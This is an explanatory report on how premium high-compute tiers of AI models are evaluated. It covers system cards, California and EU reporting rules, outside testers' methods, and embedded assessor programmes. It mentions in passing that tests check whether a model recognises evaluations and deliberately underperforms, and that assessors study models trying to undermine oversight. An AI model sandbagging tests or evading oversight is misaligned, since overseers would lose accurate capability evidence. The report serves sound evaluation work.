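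The same calculation applies to refusals. If a model complies with a certain harmful request 2% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts complies is about 15%. A judge that favours the most helpful answer might pick that one. Real attempts would not be fully independent, which lowers both this figure and the earlier one, and filters that check the final answer would still apply. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how its judge treats a refusal or a false claim, if it uses one at all. A small test of Pro on refusals and honesty would settle the matter cheaply, because these tests need far fewer tokens than a simulated break-in.

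### System cards since GPT-5.6

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI began reporting results for a range of settings. GPT-5.6's card shows how performance changes with reasoning effort, so readers can see whether it is still rising at the top setting. In the launch announcement, OpenAI also compared a single agent with its multi-agent "ultra" setting on three tests. One of them, SEC-Bench Pro, measures how well a model finds flaws in the large programs that run code in web browsers. For that test and a browsing test, OpenAI included runs with 16 agents. Mowshowitz had asked for this kind of side-by-side comparison a year earlier, though OpenAI published it in a product announcement.

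OpenAI has been inconsistent about what results at its top setting show. In the August update, it wrote that tests at maximum effort give "an upper bound of capabilities", but in the GPT-6 Astra card a few weeks later, it again called its results a lower bound. The later description is more accurate, since pro mode, ultra or a better harness could produce higher scores than maximum effort alone.

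OpenAI did use a premium configuration for its most important judgement on GPT-6 Astra, the Critical rating in cybersecurity. Its experts ran the model in the standard Codex harness at Ultra effort, with web access and up to 64 subagents, and asked it to break into a browser and an operating system. The experts supervised but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra produced a working attack on a browser build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It broke the operating system's defences within 12 hours.

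Outside testers could not have repeated that run through the API, because OpenAI does not offer Ultra as an ordinary setting there. The test also went well beyond the four agents that subscribers get by default. In this case, OpenAI tested a stronger configuration than either group could use and treated the results as a proxy for the weaker one, which is safer than the reverse.

OpenAI has also begun adding products to existing cards. On 29 September, it added a section on dots, its always-on agents, to Astra's card.

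OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers Astra and Sol together. It separates the tests that inform the High and Critical ratings from what OpenAI calls "additional informational assessments". This helps anyone deciding which tests to repeat on a premium tier, because only results in the first group bear directly on the safeguards.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is much longer than the Gemini 2.5 model cards. It has a general section on elicitation and further ones for cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also has a section on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms in them. None of the headings on misuse mentions Deep Think, which had its own card in 2025.

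### Does a new premium tier require a new report by law?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to a public reporting duty. A company must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

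The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". Computation used to answer prompts does not count. A Pro setting on unchanged weights is therefore hard to describe as a new model, and OpenAI could argue that it isn't a modified one either. The law does not define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is big enough to report, which leaves much of the decision to the companies.

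Products with their own training are easier to bring under the law. If OpenAI launched Deep Research today on a specially trained version of a frontier model, it would have a much weaker argument for publishing the system card three weeks late. Google's February 2026 upgrade of Deep Think is a harder case. It gave subscribers a product running on Gemini 3.1 Pro's weights a week before that model's standard release. If those weights were a substantial modification of Gemini 3 Pro, the duty to report arose when subscribers got access, not when API customers did.

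SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could be in breach if it called its standard results a strong proxy for the premium tier while holding internal results that showed otherwise, but probably not if it had never tested that tier.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach closely, so the answer there will probably also depend on whether a premium tier counts as a substantial modification.

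The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses this question most directly. The code is voluntary, but its signatories, which include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must update a model's safety report when there are reasonable grounds to think that the report's justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. The code says this could happen after a material change in the model's capabilities, for example through more training, new tools or an "increase in inference compute" (also called test-time compute). If a company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish updating the report before it releases the change.

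A premium tier that adds a few points on a chemistry test would probably not meet that condition, but one that moved a model across a risk threshold would. Under the code, signatories should also adapt test-time compute, harnesses and tools when they test a model, and the setup should match how they plan to sell it. A signatory that sells a Pro setting should therefore have covered it in the original assessment. Outsiders can do little to check this, because the full reports go to the EU's AI Office and companies publish at most a summary.

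## Which premium configurations have outside testers managed to test, and how?

Outside testers have published scores for at least six premium tiers, nearly all on mathematics or puzzle tests. Groups that look for dangerous capabilities have mostly published results for standard models, though sometimes with more computation than a subscriber would get. When a tier had no API, some testers typed questions into its app. Testers can also imitate the tier with the standard model, estimate its score from a curve of scores against computation, or ask the developer for access.

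### Who has tested what

| Tester | Stronger configurations with published results | What those results leave out | Reason or context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Grok 4 Heavy | Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy in Epoch's own harness | Neither had an API |
| ARC Prize | o3 preview with 1,024 attempts, GPT-5.4 Pro, upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, systems that outsiders built on API models | Web search, and many runs above $10,000 | Searches could leak private puzzles, and ARC Prize has a small budget |
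| METR | Codex, Claude Code | GPT-5-Codex inside Codex | METR doubts that it would have doubled the time horizon |
| Artificial Analysis | Codex, Claude Code, Muse Code, Claude Fable 5.2 at max effort | Each model in a rival company's product | Its coding index pairs each model with its maker's product |
| SecureBio | A "helpful-only" version of GPT-5 | GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI ran its own biology tests on both |
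| UK AISI | Models with safeguards off and up to 100 million tokens per attempt | Products as the public gets them | The tests measure underlying ability |

SecureBio's row covers only the results in OpenAI's system cards. SecureBio, METR and UK AISI don't publish all their work for developers, so a gap in the table doesn't prove that nobody ran the test. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company before publishing a shared one, so it may know more about strong configurations than its public scores show.

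ARC Prize also tests some systems that ordinary API customers can't call. It verified the February 2026 score for Gemini 3 Deep Think when Google was only beginning to take applications for API access. ARC Prize's rules also allow it to test unreleased models under confidentiality agreements. It publishes the result within 30 days of the model's release, and sponsors cannot delay or edit it.

ARC Prize sometimes has access to a setting but cannot finish testing it because of timeouts. If repeated retries fail, it omits that reasoning level and explains why. Timeouts are more common at high reasoning levels, so the strongest settings are the most likely to be missing for technical reasons.

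### Typing questions into an app

Epoch AI's usual harness for FrontierMath lets a model run Python repeatedly and then submit its answer through a special tool. For Deep Think, which had Python built in, the four evaluators instead sent one message per problem. They first used the public sample problems to develop a prompt that asked for the reasoning, followed by a short Python function that returned the answer. Epoch AI found that Deep Think did as well on those samples with this prompt as with the bare problem. Most of the replies that later broke the format either left out the function or included it twice. Epoch AI counted a reply as correct if the right answer was in the chat, and it planned to grade other app-only models the same way.

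Epoch based its statistics on the 338 non-public problems. If a subscriber could send ten prompts a day (an assumed figure, since Google promised only a fixed number), a single pass would take 34 days with one account or nine days with four. Nine of the full 350 problems produced no reply after ten tries each, which used 90 prompts. If failed prompts counted against the limit, they would add nine days for one account.

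Running the 338 problems eight times on one account would take about nine months, but Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after four months. The staff time is more manageable, at about 28 hours for one pass if it takes five minutes per problem to paste the question, save the reply and check the screenshot.

A few well-chosen questions can still be informative. Epoch gave Deep Think a school problem that the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro had got wrong. The task was to find how many trucks a company needs to deliver 80 stones of 75 pounds each if each truck can carry 2,000 pounds. Dividing the total weight by 2,000 gives three trucks, but a truck can hold only 26 whole stones, so the company needs four. Deep Think made the same mistake. One question can't show how often such errors occur, but the extra computation did not prevent this one.

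Epoch allows built-in web search on FrontierMath because the problems are unpublished and a mathematician would also look up papers. Search is much less acceptable on a published contest, where the model could look up the solution. It also makes it harder to measure what the premium tier adds if the standard model ran without search. A tester could reduce this problem by running the standard model in the same app with the same prompt, so that the premium mode is the main difference.

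ARC Prize does not allow search because a model might put part of a private puzzle into a query. Even for ordinary API tests, it requires companies to agree not to retain any data. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the 120 puzzles used for these tests still carry some risk of leaking, so ARC Prize keeps another 120 away from commercial APIs. Epoch had sensibly set Gemini not to store the conversations or train on them, but an app setting is probably weaker protection than a contract with the company.

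Google commissioned the Deep Think study from Epoch, which offers such evaluations to developers as a service. Epoch seems to have kept editorial control, since the report includes Deep Think's false citations, its failed Olympiad proofs and the truck problem. The sponsor still influences which products get this much attention. A company is more likely to pay for a study of a product it expects to do well, so commissioned studies can each be accurate and still make premium tiers as a group look better than they are. ARC Prize also accepts money and API credits from AI companies, but it discloses them and gives donors no say in what it tests.

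### Rebuilding the tier from the standard model

A tester who has only the standard model can ask it the same question many times and have a model choose the best answer, now at moderate cost. With GPT-6.2 Astra, sixteen answers of 10,000 tokens each cost $6.40. If each answer comes with a 1,000-token summary of its reasoning, a judge model can read all sixteen summaries and generate another 10,000 tokens of reasoning for about 50 cents. Doing this once for each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond would cost about $1,400.

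The tester should publish three scores from such a run: the average score of single attempts, the score of the answers the judge chose, and the share of questions that at least one attempt got right. A premium tier that only selects among the same number of attempts cannot beat the third score. If the second score is far below the third, a better judge, which the developer may have, could raise it considerably.

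The developer's main advantage is still access to the hidden reasoning. Without it, an outside judge can't tell whether the model derived an answer or guessed it, recover a useful intermediate result from a failed attempt, or stop an attempt that has gone wrong and use the tokens elsewhere. Summaries of the reasoning may not match it. In some of Deep Think's Olympiad proofs, the model seemed to have accepted an argument in its hidden reasoning and identified the gap only when it wrote the proof out.

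Outsiders have advantages too. A company has to limit computation to keep its premium tier affordable and reasonably quick for every subscriber, while an API customer can spend hundreds of dollars on one question, combine models from rival companies, and add a checker designed for the task.

The company Poetiq built a system for ARC-AGI-2 that proposes a solution, evaluates the feedback, revises the solution and audits itself before it answers. According to The Decoder, Poetiq combined Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 with open-source models. IntuitionLabs reports that the version ARC Prize verified in December 2025 was built on Gemini 3 Pro and scored 54%. Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 31.1%, and Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model verified by then, scored 37.6%. Six days later OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, a premium model that scored 54.2%, about the same as Poetiq had achieved with a standard model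 already on sale.

Later systems scored even higher. IntuitionLabs lists 97.9% for one by Confluence Lab and 95.1% for one by Imbue, compared with 84.6% for the upgraded Deep Think and 83.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro. These puzzles suit the approach unusually well because each comes with solved examples, so a system can test a proposed rule and discard it if it gives the wrong grid. A plan for a laboratory experiment can't be checked this way, so a home-made tier would probably gain much less there.

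The method also can't copy special training such as codex-1's, although it might reach a similar score. Testers can check their imitation against a tier they can call. OpenAI's pro mode, for example, is now on the API, so a tester could run both on the same questions. If they gave similar results, it would be more reasonable to use the imitation in place of a configuration that remains app-only.

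### Measuring scores at several compute budgets

A tester can run the standard model at several levels of computation and publish the score at each level, instead of copying a premium tier. After testing the o3 preview in 2024, ARC Prize began requiring a cost figure with every score. Its leaderboard plots scores against cost, with a line connecting each model's results at different reasoning levels. According to ARC Prize, these lines typically flatten as reasoning time increases.

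A tester who knows how much computation a premium tier uses can roughly estimate its score from such a curve. For example, if pro mode bills five times as many tokens as standard mode, that is about 2.3 doublings. If the standard model has been gaining three points per doubling, pro mode should score about seven points higher. The estimate assumes that pro mode uses its tokens about as well as the method behind the curve. Testers can't place an app-only tier on the curve because they don't know how many tokens it uses.

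ARC Prize has results for the o3 preview at only two computing budgets on the same puzzles, which is too few to extrapolate from. The model's score rose 11.8 points, to 87.5%, when its computation increased 172-fold. If another 172-fold increase added the same number of points, the score would reach 99.3%, at about $784,000 per puzzle, but nobody can tell from two results whether the gains were already shrinking.

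Extrapolating from even three results can mislead. In Epoch's repeated runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, the share of problems solved at least once was 29% after one run, 35% after two, 39% after four and 46% after 32. If we had only the first three figures and assumed that each doubling would keep adding the average of five points, we would have predicted 54% after 32 runs. If we had instead assumed that the gain, which had fallen from six points to four, would keep falling by two with each doubling until it reached zero, we would have predicted 41%.

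Extrapolation is reasonable over a short distance, perhaps one doubling past the last measurement, when there are at least four or five points and the curve is smooth. A tester can check this by leaving out the largest budget, predicting its score from the others and measuring the error. The weights and harness must stay the same. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply with reasoning effort in one harness and hardly at all in another, so a tester could not have predicted either curve from the other. The computation must also be used in the same way, because a curve for longer attempts is weak evidence about a tier that runs many attempts in parallel.

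A flat curve at zero is particularly hard to interpret because the model may have run out of tokens, as in the shorter runs of UK AISI's simulated attack "The Last Ones". On long tasks, testers can look for partial progress, such as the number of steps the model completes within its token budget. If that number is still rising as the budget increases, the budget is too small.

### Access from the developer

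A developer can remove most of these obstacles by letting outsiders test inside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such programmes in the autumn of 2026. These focus mainly on whether models behave safely and whether the companies would notice if they did not, so premium tiers are a minor concern, if they are covered at all.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings but cannot veto their reports. Anthropic is also working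 with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

METR's first report under the arrangement examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and to list what it could and could not discuss.

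How a premium tier works is the same sort of information. An assessor might learn how many attempts a Pro setting makes and how it chooses among them, but not be allowed to publish either. A result alone, such as "the premium tier scored four points higher than the standard model", should be easier to get approved for publication.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes work on alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The table lists these agreements alongside METR's agreement with Anthropic and UK AISI's testing.

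| Tester and developer | Subject | What it may publish | Premium settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | Its own reports, with redactions | Probably within reach through staff tools |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine oversight | Two reports, with redactions | Not among its four questions |
| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring | Independent findings, with redactions | Not the subject |
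| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Results on released models only, with redactions | Not mentioned in the terms |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Some findings as the work goes on | Not the subject |
| UK AISI, several developers | Chiefly cyberattacks, in the results covered here | Has published its own reports | Large token budgets instead |

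The agreements differ in ways that would affect a test of a premium tier. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, beginning in early December, with access to a few models and their raw reasoning. At least one is for internal use only, and Transluce may not publish results about it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff. If Transluce asks for more access and OpenAI refuses, Transluce will report the refusal.

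According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work at OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, so an engineer's casual explanation of how pro mode selects an answer would not be enough for a report. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

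Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agreed. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Testers may not need employee-level access to measure a premium tier. They could answer most questions about capability with an account that has no message limits, permission to automate it and a record of the tokens used. Access to the raw reasoning would mainly help them explain the results.

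Speed matters more, because companies replace their models so often. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. That is reasonable for an exploitable security flaw. But OpenAI moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in eleven weeks, so a long delay would make a premium tier's score useless to people deciding whether to worry about that tier.

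Testers also need enough time before release. METR had relatively little time to test o3 and o4-mini in 2025 and expected that more elicitation work would have raised their scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that, until recently, outsiders often received only the final version of a model shortly before its release. Tests before launch also can't cover features added to a premium tier later, such as the parallel agents OpenAI added to GPT-6 Pro about six weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out.

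UK AISI's access is the most useful of these for judging severe misuse. It has tested OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards off and with budgets that let them work for a long time. These tests cover much of what a premium tier might add to hacking, though they don't reproduce any product. They also don't show what a coordinated group of agents, such as OpenAI's ultra setting, would do on the same networks.

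### What a report has to state

Readers need more than a model's name and score to know what someone tested. ARC Prize comes close to a good standard for API tests. It publishes a configuration file with the model's name, reasoning level and token limit, and the file must declare any tools. For its first two tests, it also releases the model's outputs, running times and costs. For ARC-AGI-3, it labels the harness and lets readers replay each game.

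Reports of tests done inside a company also need to state the terms of access, including who paid, who approved the staff and what the developer removed, because any of these could affect which results readers see. Transluce will use AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for documenting the conditions under which evaluators work.

Reports on premium tiers also need evidence that the premium setting was on. In an app, a screenshot can provide it. Through an API, the billed token count is better evidence than the request, because at least one cloud service has accepted the pro setting and ignored it.

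Epoch's Deep Think study is a useful example because it reported nearly everything that a tester outside the company could know.

| What a report should state | Epoch's test of Deep Think |
|---|---|
| Product and route | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, in the Gemini app |
| Version | The public version, over several days of testing |
| Evidence of the setting | A screenshot for each problem, checked by a colleague |
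| Harness and tools | Google's app, with built-in search and code execution |
| Prompt | One published template, one message per problem |
| Attempts | One reply per problem, with up to ten tries to get it |
| Missing replies | Nine of 350 |
| Grading | Right answer in the chat, including nine that staff accepted by hand |
| Safeguards | Those in the public app |
| Funding and control | Google commissioned the study, Epoch had editorial control |
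| Computation per answer | Unknown |

Only Google could have filled in the last row. A tester using a tier on the API can report the average number of billed tokens per answer, the effort level, any token or time limit, and the price on the day of the test.
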